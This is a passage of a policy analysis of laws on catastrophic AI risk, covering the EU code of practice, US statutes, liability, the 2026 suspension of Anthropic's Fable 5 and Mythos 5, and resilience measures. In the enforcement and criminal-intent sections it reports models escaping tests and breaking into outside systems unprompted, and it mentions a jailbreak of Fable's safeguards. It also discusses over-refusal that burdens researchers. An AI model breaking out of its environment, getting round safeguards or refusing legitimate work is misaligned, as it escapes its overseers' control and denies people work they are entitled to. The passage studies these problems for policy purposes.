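3. add the four specified risks, even if the first two steps didn't produce them;
4. develop scenarios for each risk, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm;
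5. decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests;
6. if they aren't, add safeguards and repeat the process before going ahead.

In the first step, signatories must draw on many examples of risks, from attacks on infrastructure to concentration of power and the welfare of animals. They must also consider serious incidents, near misses, and any relevant information sent by the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement arm) or its scientific panel. An official who learns of a new danger can therefore write to every signatory, and each must take the warning into account. This has some of the same effect as adding the danger to a list, but doesn't require an amendment.

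Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act covers a person who uses a model to kill on a large scale by an unlisted means. The European procedure can cover this case as a risk to public security, provided that the model's help depends on advanced capabilities. A company's lawyers might object that one person's attack doesn't spread "at scale across the value chain", but that argument would be awkward to make because it would apply equally to a single biological attack, which the code names.

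The code still treats unlisted risks less strictly. For each specified risk, a company must define measurable tiers of danger, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. The code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but as part of studying a risk the company has already identified. A company could therefore carry out the first two steps mostly by reading reports and concluding that no other risk looked systemic.

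CSET thinks the code could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt it. American law has no comparable requirement that companies consider unlisted dangers.

#### What providers have found

By December 2026, there was no clear public sign that any provider had used the procedure to identify a systemic risk beyond the four. OpenAI's May 2026 framework, written partly for the code, lists the same four. Companies send their full reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only where necessary, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies searched thoroughly for other risks and found none, or barely looked.

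The Commission seems to expect more than four risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began in August, the Commission's description of the risks providers must address also included threats to fundamental rights. The AI Office could learn a lot by comparing what companies listed in the first step and why they rejected each item. If five companies submit nearly identical lists and reasons, they probably copied the lists from the code's examples.

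#### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On August 29 the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

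In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that both companies had replied by November 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies, and it had not fined either company.

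The first dispute is whether the Act applies to models still in testing. Article 3 excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the test incidents. A Commission official told journalists that the rules don't apply during the test phase, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face breach (quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, the duty to prevent harm from an unreleased model starts only once the harm has begun.

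These cases will test the half of the code that names specific risks, because it lists both cyberattacks and loss of control. To test the open-ended half, the AI Office would have to argue that a company should have identified a risk nobody had specified. Officials may not attempt that for a long time, because they have easier cases and limited staff. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an AP article carried by KIRO 7, reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit alone.

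Employees may expose more breaches than inspectors do. The AI Office has an anonymous channel for employees' reports, and companies that build products on someone else's model can file formal complaints about that model. The public has a separate complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains.

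### What "foreseeable" does to a new pathway

The European definition and SB 53 both use the word "foreseeable". In SB 53, it limits a list that is already short. The word matters far more in an open-ended rule, because it can exclude the dangers the rule was meant to add.

A model could help someone carry out a mass killing by a method that nobody has yet described. Whether that method is foreseeable depends on how much detail the rule requires the developer to have foreseen.

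| What people know | Must foresee this method | Must foresee this kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has described the method | Not foreseeable | Foreseeable, since people have always looked for new ways to kill |
| One of the developer's testers notices something odd, and nobody follows it up | Arguable | Foreseeable |
| Scientists publish a warning | Foreseeable | Foreseeable |

On the first reading, the open-ended rule covers a danger only after somebody has described it. The rule works like a list that updates automatically whenever a credible warning appears, which is better than waiting for Congress. Mirror life, for example, would have become foreseeable by December 2024 without any legislature acting.

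On the second reading, "foreseeable" excludes almost nothing. Every developer knows that some people want to commit mass murder, so every method of doing it would be foreseeable, and a court could blame a company for failing to prevent something that no expert had imagined. Judges are unlikely to accept that, particularly if the penalty is large.

A workable reading between these two would treat a danger as foreseeable if a competent search would have revealed it. The case in the second row of the table would then count against the developer, because a careful company would have followed up the tester's report. This standard also removes the advantage of not looking for dangers. If only actual knowledge mattered, the company that searched hardest would face the most liability.

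Parts of the code support a broad reading. Signatories are supposed to interpret it according to its purpose, and it invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. Under the Act, a risk can also qualify without anyone having to foresee it, through a model's reach or through effects that have already occurred, but neither route helps much with a rare attack that hasn't happened yet.

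Another part of the Act shows how drafters can make "foreseeable" stricter. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned certain systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban covers a system not designed for this purpose if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Requiring a reproducible outcome makes sense for images because an inspector can prompt the system to generate one. If legislators used the same phrase in a rule on mass harm, a regulator might have to show that a model reliably helps with a method that nobody should test.

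### Safeguards that need no named pathway

Some precautions work against dangers nobody has described, because they control who uses a model, how quickly it spreads or how soon others learn of a problem. The European code includes versions of all the precautions below.

**Verified access** limits the most powerful functions to users whose identity and work the developer has checked. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities. The developer has to decide which functions are powerful enough to restrict, but doesn't have to predict every misuse. Misuse can still happen if a vetted user turns out to be malicious or if someone malicious gets a vetted user's password.

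**Misuse monitoring** looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, such as repeated attempts to get round safeguards, or a group of new accounts that behave like one user. Even when it misses a plan made up of harmless-looking requests, the records can help investigators work out what happened and may let a developer stop a second attack that uses the same method. The code suggests techniques that protect users' privacy, which matters because nearly all monitored users are doing nothing wrong.

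**Incident reporting** spreads knowledge of a new danger before it causes a catastrophe. After learning that their model was involved, signatories must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a single death by any pathway within ten, and serious harm to health or property within fifteen. The 50-casualty threshold in American laws would work poorly for reports, because the first sign of a new method is likely to be a small or failed attack.

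In a **staged release**, the developer gives a model to a few users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Some dangers will show up while the developer can still withdraw the model. But a patient attacker can wait for the last stage, and the method fails once the developer publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall every copy.

**Protection of weights** prevents thieves from running a model without these safeguards. The code requires signatories to plan for insiders and for outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It exempts a model less capable than one anyone can already download. This follows the logic of uplift, because stealing the weaker model would add little to what a thief could get for free.

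These safeguards have some support among specialists. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. Depending on the type of risk, between 70% and 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and between 62% and 87% said the same of outside audits before release. Nobody has yet measured how much harm the measures prevent.

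A law could require all five without settling the argument about lists. It would still need a way to decide which models they apply to, and compute, general capability or company spending would be enough.

### Objections and replies

#### Helpful and harmful help are often the same

A water company may ask a model to find the weakest points in its network so that it can repair them, but an attacker could use the same report to plan an attack. A rule about content can't distinguish between these uses. A rule that covers every pathway to catastrophe has this problem in every field, while a rule that lists specific weapons has it only in the few fields it covers.

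Verified access is the best available reply, because the water company can prove who it is. This works for a small number of powerful functions, but not for ordinary questions about chemistry, engineering or crowd management. Millions of people ask those questions for good reasons, and few would want to show identification first. A broad law will probably have to tolerate some risk from that kind of help or rely on other protections, such as controls on materials.

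#### Developers can't foresee the unforeseeable

Companies can't foresee every danger, and a law that punished them for every surprise would be unfair. The duty to search avoids this by judging a company's effort instead of the result, just as a doctor who orders the right tests isn't negligent for missing a disease unknown to medicine.

However, if a company can comply by searching competently and finding nothing, the public has less protection than "covers every pathway" implies. Supporters of broad rules should admit that these rules mainly shorten the time between the first warning and the first precaution.

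#### Vague duties invite arbitrary enforcement or empty compliance

An official with a vague power can use it against a company the government dislikes. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, it is a reason to prefer even broad written rules to pressure with no rules.

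Empty compliance seems the more likely problem in Europe. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office enforces the law using definitions that companies partly set for themselves. A company decides what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nobody requires it to disclose that these were choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

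When a company justifies releasing a model, the code already requires it to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A company might write that a model is safe because no user has got past its filters for longer than a day. If somebody then gets past them for a month and the company doesn't update its report, the regulator can ask why without having to interpret "acceptable risk". A legislature that adopts a broad duty could copy this requirement almost word for word.

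The code also offers some certainty about internal responsibilities, which shows how written guidance can make vague duties clearer. It requires companies to divide four roles among their staff and directors: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring it and providing assurance. A company is presumed to comply if it follows a detailed description of who should do what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) still found enough uncertainty in this part to justify writing a legal analysis and a checklist.

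#### Broad refusals would burden researchers

A developer worried about unknown dangers may train its model to refuse anything unusual, and unusual questions are a large part of research.

The code describes methods that reduce a biological risk without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" as an advance in safety, but acknowledges that such precision takes more work than a blunt refusal. A company in a hurry may therefore choose the refusal. Legislators could discourage this by making developers report how often their models refuse harmless professional questions, as well as how often they answer dangerous ones. Without both figures, a regulator will tend to reward the more cautious company even if its caution prevents no additional harm.

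#### Large firms cope best

Even a small company needs a minimum number of lawyers, testers and security engineers to comply. If compliance cost $6 million a year, it would take 0.6% of a $1 billion research budget but 12% of a $50 million one. Broad duties are likely to burden small firms more than a list of named dangers would, because a firm can buy a standard test for a listed danger but has to think through unlisted ones itself.

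The usual reply is to exempt small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold exempts them completely, while the European code lets smaller companies write shorter reports and assign fewer people to oversight. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that the 10^25 presumption could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission changes it, which would bring in many firms far from the frontier.

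But exemptions leave small companies with dangerous models outside the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that models well behind the frontier may one day let many people cause mass harm, and say they have no very good answer. They write that strict limits on who may own or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. The only measure they consider clearly justified in such a world is a massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

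## The argument that existing law already covers the harm

Murder is a crime whatever weapon the killer uses, and many critics of AI legislation think laws of that kind are enough. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Mass killing and preparing for it are crimes, whatever tool the killer uses.
2. A law that forbids a harm covers new ways of causing it, so nobody has to update a list.
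3. Rules aimed at AI burden lawful uses and soon go out of date.
4. Therefore AI needs no special law.

The second premise is also the main complaint against named-harm rules. Murder law is almost purely outcome-based, because it specifies a result and ignores the means. People who want broader AI rules and people who want none therefore agree that lists of named harms miss new dangers. The first group concludes that developers should have wider duties, while the second concludes that lawmakers should punish whoever does the harm and leave the technology alone.

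### Who makes the argument

The technology trade group NetChoice (2023) wrote that harm from people who misuse AI is "often already covered by existing law". Its examples included discrimination, deceptive marketing and deepfake images. In September 2024 the FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, announced cases against several companies, one of which sold an AI tool for creating fake reviews. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said, "There is no AI exemption from the laws on the books." The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes the head of another federal agency using almost the same words a year earlier.

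The venture capital firm a16z, which backs AI start-ups, has made the argument too. Its *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* objects that rules on building models won't change whether a criminal is liable for using one. In a January 2026 podcast, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, its staff added that such rules are hard to define and easy to evade. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, expects special penalties for AI to deter people from using it and to favour large firms over start-ups and non-profits.

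The International Center for Law & Economics makes a fuller version of this argument in *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*. It argues that AI is a collection of very different methods, so a rule for all of them will restrict harmless uses and still miss harmful ones. The center calls these mistakes "targeting errors" in separate comments to regulators. It prefers laws about harmful outcomes, which courts enforce mostly after the harm has happened. Its precedent for waiting is a 2004 act of Congress that restricted new safety rules for commercial spaceflight while the industry was young.

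The spaceflight precedent is weaker than it looks because the restriction concerned only the safety of people who chose to board the spacecraft. The government kept its power to license launches and protect people on the ground. The victims of an AI-assisted attack would be comparable to those bystanders.

The other examples are also a poor guide to mass harm. The FTC's cases show that old law works against AI-assisted deception, but fraud is common, so courts and agencies get plenty of practice with it. Its victims survive to complain, and the fraudster can often repay at least some of the money. None of this can be assumed about an attack that kills thousands of people.

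Few people seem to hold this conclusion without qualification, and several of these critics leave room for exceptions. The International Center for Law & Economics directs its argument at state laws and thinks Congress should handle problems on the scale of existential risk. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* accepts that Congress may have to fill gaps in existing law if there is evidence of marginal risk. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for Cato, Londono (2026) says the next Congress could pass light-touch regulation that "addresses core concerns".

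### The law of the horse

The argument is older than modern AI. At a conference on internet law, the American judge Frank Easterbrook told specialists that their subject made no more sense than a "law of the horse". In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) explained that courts have decided many cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them. A student who read every kicking case still wouldn't understand the law of injuries very well. He thought it better to study the general rules and then apply them to horses.

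Easterbrook also doubted that lawyers understood computers well enough to write rules for them. He expected his own knowledge to be out of date in five years, "if not five months". He advised developing sound general law, applying it to computer networks, and otherwise letting people make their own arrangements.

The last part of that advice depends on his subject, intellectual property. If the law gives a right to the wrong person, the parties can correct the mistake by trading the right. Easterbrook therefore wanted legislators to choose rules that people could easily reverse. Nobody can bargain with a future mass murderer, and deaths can't be reversed, so his case for restraint is much weaker where mistakes are fatal. But his doubts about lawyers' forecasts apply to AI as strongly as they did to the internet.

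Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who had been at the conference, replied that general rules often depend on facts that a new technology changes. His example in *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) was the sale of pornography to children. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, so a ban on such sales mostly works. The operator of a website in the 1990s couldn't see its visitors, so the same ban achieved far less online.

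Lessig identified four things that restrain people: law, social norms, prices and what he called architecture, meaning the physical world or the design of software. A thief might leave a safe alone because theft is illegal, or because the safe is too heavy to carry. If someone invents a machine that makes safes easy to lift, theft law stays the same but protects less property. Legislators could respond with longer prison sentences for theft or regulate the machine.

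Probably the best reply to the argument from existing law is that murder law has never had to prevent mass killing by itself, because most people who wanted to kill thousands didn't know how. If models remove that obstacle, the law will still cover the crime, but preventing it will depend more on the law. This reply requires evidence of uplift, however. If a model adds nothing to what a killer could already do, mass killing is as difficult as before, and preventing it depends no more on the law than it did.

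### What US law covers

Existing law is a mixture of general prohibitions and lists.

| Law | What it covers | What a prosecutor or claimant must usually prove | Unlisted means of mass killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder, attempt and conspiracy | Killing, and steps towards it | Intent, or something close to it | Covered |
| Biological weapons statute (18 U.S.C. 175) | Making or possessing biological weapons | Knowledge | Not covered |
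| Ban on teaching weapons-making (18 U.S.C. 842(p)) | Instructions for explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction | Intent or knowledge that someone will use them for violence | Covered only if it fits a category |
| Computer crime law (18 U.S.C. 1030) | Breaking into or damaging computers | Usually intent | Covered only if it involves a computer |
| Negligence and product liability | Careless conduct and defective products | Causation, and carelessness or a defect | Covered |
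| Export controls | Sending controlled technology to foreigners | That the transaction needed a licence | Possibly covered |

#### Criminal law

The biological weapons statute covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, and carries a sentence of up to life in prison. A lesser offence covers anyone who knowingly possesses a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, even if prosecutors can't prove a plan to use it. Police can therefore arrest someone they discover preparing an attack before anyone is hurt, so critics who sometimes say that existing law acts only after the harm exaggerate in the case of criminal law.

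The statutes cited to show that AI needs no special law are themselves special laws. Congress passed the biological weapons statute in 1990, although murder was already illegal, and the computer crime law in the 1980s, although trespass and theft were too. In both cases legislators decided that a particular technology needed its own rule, which allowed police to act earlier or removed doubts about how old words applied.

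The ban on teaching weapons-making comes closest to covering a chatbot that helps an attacker. But it applies only if the teacher intends the lesson to further a violent federal crime, or knows that a particular student intends to commit one. A developer with millions of users rarely has such intent or knowledge. The ban also covers only listed weapons, so instructions for an unfamiliar means of killing might fall outside it. A person who deliberately gave such instructions to a murderer could still be guilty of aiding the murder.

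In the best-known civil case on such instructions, relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers in the 1990s, and a federal appeals court let the claim proceed. Willems (2026) points out in *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice* that the publisher had made the unusual concession that it intended to help murderers. A company that trains its model to refuse requests for such instructions is in nearly the opposite position.

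#### Civil liability

People injured by an AI-assisted attack could sue the developer for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care. They could also argue that the model was a defective product, though courts have not settled when software counts as a product. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* describes existing liability law as general-purpose and already adapting to AI.

The Lexington Institute's *The Many AI Guardrails We Already Have and the Best Way Forward* predicts that if Anthropic's Mythos model had harmed businesses and hospitals, "legions of product liability attorneys" would have pursued the "cash-rich company". That seems right, and the prospect of such lawsuits gives developers some reason to be careful. Unlike the biological weapons statute, negligence law also covers means of harm that nobody has listed.

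#### Export controls

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that sharing certain biological information with a foreigner counts as an export even if both people are in the same San Francisco office. The rules exclude published information, but a model might combine public facts into new information that the rules control. If a released model gave such information to foreign users, its developer could be responsible, which gives the developer a reason to test the model carefully.

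The same rules make testing harder. Many leading biosecurity experts who work with American developers are foreign nationals. Getting a licence to share sensitive results with them can take a month or more, while developers often want to finish their tests within weeks. The Commerce Department's rules partially exempt 43 cooperating countries, but the State Department's rules on military technology have no such exemption for biological agents. A developer may therefore test only with American staff, or test less. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the government for general permission to run these tests.

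Bloomfield and colleagues want officials to clarify the rules and create a narrow exemption. Their example complicates the claim that special rules are more burdensome than existing law. Congress and the agencies wrote export law before anyone tested chatbots for dangerous biology, and its wording now obstructs a precaution that almost everybody supports.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

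In June 2026 the Trump administration used export law to take two frontier models off the market, which no government had done before. Anthropic received the order in a Commerce Department letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off every foreign national's access, including that of its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

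The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks also wrote that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too.

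#### How the order worked

Export controls normally depend on a list of items, each with its own classification. The Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have added model weights to that list. Officials instead sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

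The letter worked like a catch-all clause, letting officials act within hours on a danger their list omitted, as supporters of technology-neutral law would predict. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, by contrast, would have required a finding of imminent catastrophic risk through a listed pathway.

But it is doubtful whether the law allowed the order. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that someone who uses a model over the internet receives an answer and never sees the weights. Commerce's earlier guidance treated cloud computing as a service that these controls don't cover, and stated that potential access alone doesn't count as releasing technology. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, without explaining which military uses the models served.

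Commerce could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its replies to huge numbers of questions. The Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because the rules don't treat ordinary software as released source code merely because an expert could reconstruct it. Rozenshtein is more willing to call the legal basis plausible, at least for the weights and some dangerous answers. He notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members doubted existing law went that far.

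#### How the dispute ended

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. Three days later Commerce let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to certain American organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* quotes the new letter, which listed the approved organisations in an annex. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objecting to "the government picking the customers".

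Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. These commitments look much like the duties in proposed AI laws, except that no legislature wrote them and they bind only one company.

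*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, attacks the whole approach. It argues that export controls need a physical item that officials can track, whereas an American could forward a model's answers to a foreigner. It also objects that Commerce had published no criteria and gave no notice. Two weeks earlier, the president had signed an order on AI security tests that ruled out mandatory licences for frontier models.

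The disagreement was partly about uplift, since Anthropic claimed that its model added nothing to what GPT-5.5 could already do. A law with an uplift test would have made officials address that claim before acting, while export law let them ignore it. The order also named only foreigners, so an American planning an attack would have lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign customers from American ones. Relying on existing law also didn't give companies the light and predictable treatment that its supporters expect. The Cato Institute had itself warned that agencies might interpret general laws too aggressively when applying them to AI.

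The most forceful use of existing law so far led both Anthropic and Rozenshtein to conclude that Congress should pass a new law setting out a proper process for blocking dangerous models.

### What existing law misses

#### Nobody may have had criminal intent

Most serious crimes require intent, knowledge or recklessness. A person who uses a model to commit murder has the intent, but the developer usually doesn't. When a model acts without instructions, there may be no guilty person. If OpenAI's staff had ordered the Hugging Face break-in, it would have been a straightforward computer crime. But nobody ordered it, and it is hard to see who had the intent the statute requires.

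#### Some attackers don't fear punishment

A life sentence does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, so criminal law helps only if the police find out in time. The developer may have the best evidence, in the user's conversations, but American law doesn't generally require companies to report customers who seem to be planning a crime. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity partly fills this gap for one company. A general duty to report would need new legislation, which would have to account for novelists, nervous students and other innocent people who ask alarming questions.

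#### The damage can exceed what the company owns

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million. If the developer has assets of $20 billion, a court can't collect more than that, so the most it can expect to pay is:

0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million

A developer that cared only about money would spend up to $20 million to remove the risk, although the public would gain from spending 25 times as much. Limited liability makes this worse for small companies. A start-up with $10 million would face an expected cost of only $10,000 for the same disaster. Lawsuits therefore give the weakest incentives to companies whose possible harm is largest relative to their size.

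#### Causation is hard to prove

If a killer used two chatbots, a textbook and advice from a former colleague, each chatbot's developer would argue that the attack would have happened without its model. The survivors would have to prove uplift for one attacker after the event, which could be harder than proving it in an experiment with hundreds of participants. If the killer ran a downloaded model at home, there may be no record of its answers.

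Courts often decide that a criminal's deliberate choice breaks the connection between an earlier mistake and the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable. A developer that has published a report on biological misuse could hardly call such misuse unforeseeable, but it would have a much better defence if the attacker used a means that nobody had described. Negligence law therefore covers unlisted dangers in principle but may fail to compensate their victims.

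#### Civil law mostly acts afterwards

Compensation can't restore the dead, but the prospect of paying it can prevent harm. That works only if the company knows about the danger, expects to be found liable, and expects to still exist when claims are made. Criminal law can intervene earlier, but only against people who have already taken steps towards a crime. This leaves a gap when a careless developer has a dangerous model but its users have done nothing yet. Export law briefly filled that gap in June 2026, on a legal theory that a court might reject.

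Uncertainty about what counts as existing law would also affect any attempt to write this position into a statute. Proposals to stop states from regulating AI usually exempt "generally applicable" laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* predicts a great deal of litigation over that phrase, with courts reaching different conclusions.

### Raising or lowering developers' liability

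Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed changes to civil liability that would address several of these gaps. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The developer would then pay for harm that results from that danger, even if it had been careful. Victims would no longer have to identify the precaution the developer should have taken, but they would still have to prove causation.

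Weil's more unusual proposal is to have courts award punitive damages (money beyond compensation) after smaller accidents that could have become disasters too large for any company to pay for. The extra sum would reflect the risk of such a disaster. He also favours compulsory insurance, which would make an insurer examine the developer's safety practices before anything went wrong.

The earlier figures show how the punitive damages would work. The developer faces an expected cost of $20 million for a risk that costs the public $500 million, which leaves a gap of $480 million. Suppose the same weakness has a 1 in 10 chance of first causing a small accident, with $10 million in damage. To close the gap, the court would have to add:

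$480 million ÷ 0.1 = $4.8 billion

The developer could pay that, and the prospect of doing so would give it a reason to take the full risk into account. But the award would be 480 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple. The jury would also need an estimate of how likely the disaster had been, and nobody has reliable estimates even for biological weapons. Some disasters also happen without an earlier, smaller accident for which a court could award these damages.

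Strict liability would cover every pathway to harm without requiring a regulator to list them. A company that must pay for harm even when it was not at fault also has a reason to look for dangers nobody has named. Judges could make some of the move to strict liability without a new statute. Weil's position is therefore close to that of people who trust existing law, but he thinks the law in its present form is too weak for catastrophes.

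By contrast, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill in April 2026 that would limit developers' liability for critical harms. The bill apparently hadn't become law by late November. Tam's *United States* lists annual independent audits from 2028 among Illinois's requirements but mentions no limit on liability.

A limit on liability is hard to reconcile with the argument from existing law. If the reason for having no special rules is that injured people can sue, restricting those lawsuits removes that reason. The limit might still make sense as an exchange in which companies accept strict duties beforehand and face smaller claims afterwards. The public's protection would then depend on how good those duties were, including whether they covered unlisted dangers.

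### Physical bottlenecks

A middle position is that existing law isn't enough, but the new rules should apply to something other than AI models. Dean Ball argued for this in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2024, before he co-wrote the proposal to regulate frontier developers as companies. He argued that software is a form of knowledge and spreads the same way, so a government trying to keep every dangerous model from every criminal would have to remove data sets and programming tools from the internet, which would take something like China's national censorship system.

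Biological weapons require equipment and materials as well as instructions, so Ball proposed export controls on machines that make DNA, mandatory screening of DNA orders, and identity checks on customers of automated laboratories. These measures would make it hard for someone to carry out dangerous instructions from a model.

Ball doubted that language models added much to what anyone could find online, and cited the RAND study, whose participants used models from 2023. Bloomfield and colleagues report that by the summer of 2025, four leading developers had disclosed that their models often exceeded human experts in biological knowledge. This knowledge makes controls on materials more valuable, but it weakens Ball's reasons for leaving the models unregulated.

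Wang and colleagues reach a similar recommendation through a different argument. They want regulators to look at the whole "risk chain" for a particular use, meaning everything that must happen between a model's answer and the harm. Regulators would then strengthen whatever in that chain already limits the harm. For a biological weapon, the seller of materials is an obvious place to start.

#### Gene synthesis screening

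Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders and customers. Many do so voluntarily, but a dishonest buyer can go to one that doesn't. US rules have applied mainly through conditions on research funding. A 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed that deadline.

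At that time no federal statute required every seller to screen. Bills to impose such a requirement have been before Congress since 2023. A condition on federal grants can't replace such a requirement, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a grant.

Screening also needs regular maintenance. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a study in *Science* that found AI-enabled weaknesses in screening and helped companies repair them. A statute that fixed the screening method in 2026 would soon be out of date, as would one with a fixed list of AI dangers. Legislators could instead require sellers to meet a standard that an agency keeps current.

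### Resilience

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues against treating AI like nuclear weapons. Once one company has built a model with a dangerous ability, the cost of matching that ability falls quickly, so controls on who may have it would have to become more intrusive each year. Toner proposes that governments and companies use the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first such model and the point when nearly anyone can get one, to improve the defences that will be needed afterwards.

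The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a model often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. The effective defences against fraudulent email, for example, are mostly in mail systems and browsers, and they work no matter who or what wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to spread protection across society, so that one failed safeguard doesn't lead to disaster.

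These measures affect different parts of the formula for expected harm. Criminal law is meant to reduce the number of attempts, and controls on materials reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. Resilience can reduce that chance too, but its most distinctive benefit is reducing the harm from attacks that succeed. If better emergency care halves the deaths from an attack, it does so whether or not the attacker used AI.

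The main objection is that resilience may take too long to build. Software companies can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but a water system may take years to replace, and other developers may catch up much sooner than that. Resilience also costs public money, while the profits from the models go to their developers. A levy on developers could cover part of the cost, but that would be an AI-specific law.

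### How much would this help against an unlisted pathway?

Controls on materials help only when someone knows which materials matter. DNA screening, for example, does nothing about an attack that needs no DNA. A rule about bottlenecks is therefore another named-harm rule, except that it lists supplies instead of weapons. It is broader than a list of particular agents because it can cover new weapons that depend on the same supplies, but it would not stop a killer who uses only common household goods.

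Many defences have the same limitation. A vaccine protects against one disease or a few related ones, and a software patch fixes one flaw. Spare hospital beds, food reserves, and backup power and communications help in almost any emergency. These are the only measures in this section that would reduce the harm from a kind of attack that nobody had anticipated and no court had considered, though by an unknown amount. They would do little against an attack that kills everyone it reaches within minutes.

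Resilience also depends on information, because defenders can use Toner's interval only if they learn what the newest models can do. At first, the developers may be the only people who know. They have sometimes shared such information voluntarily and might do so again, but a government that wants to count on getting it would need to require developers to test their models and report unexpected dangers, including ones that aren't on any list.
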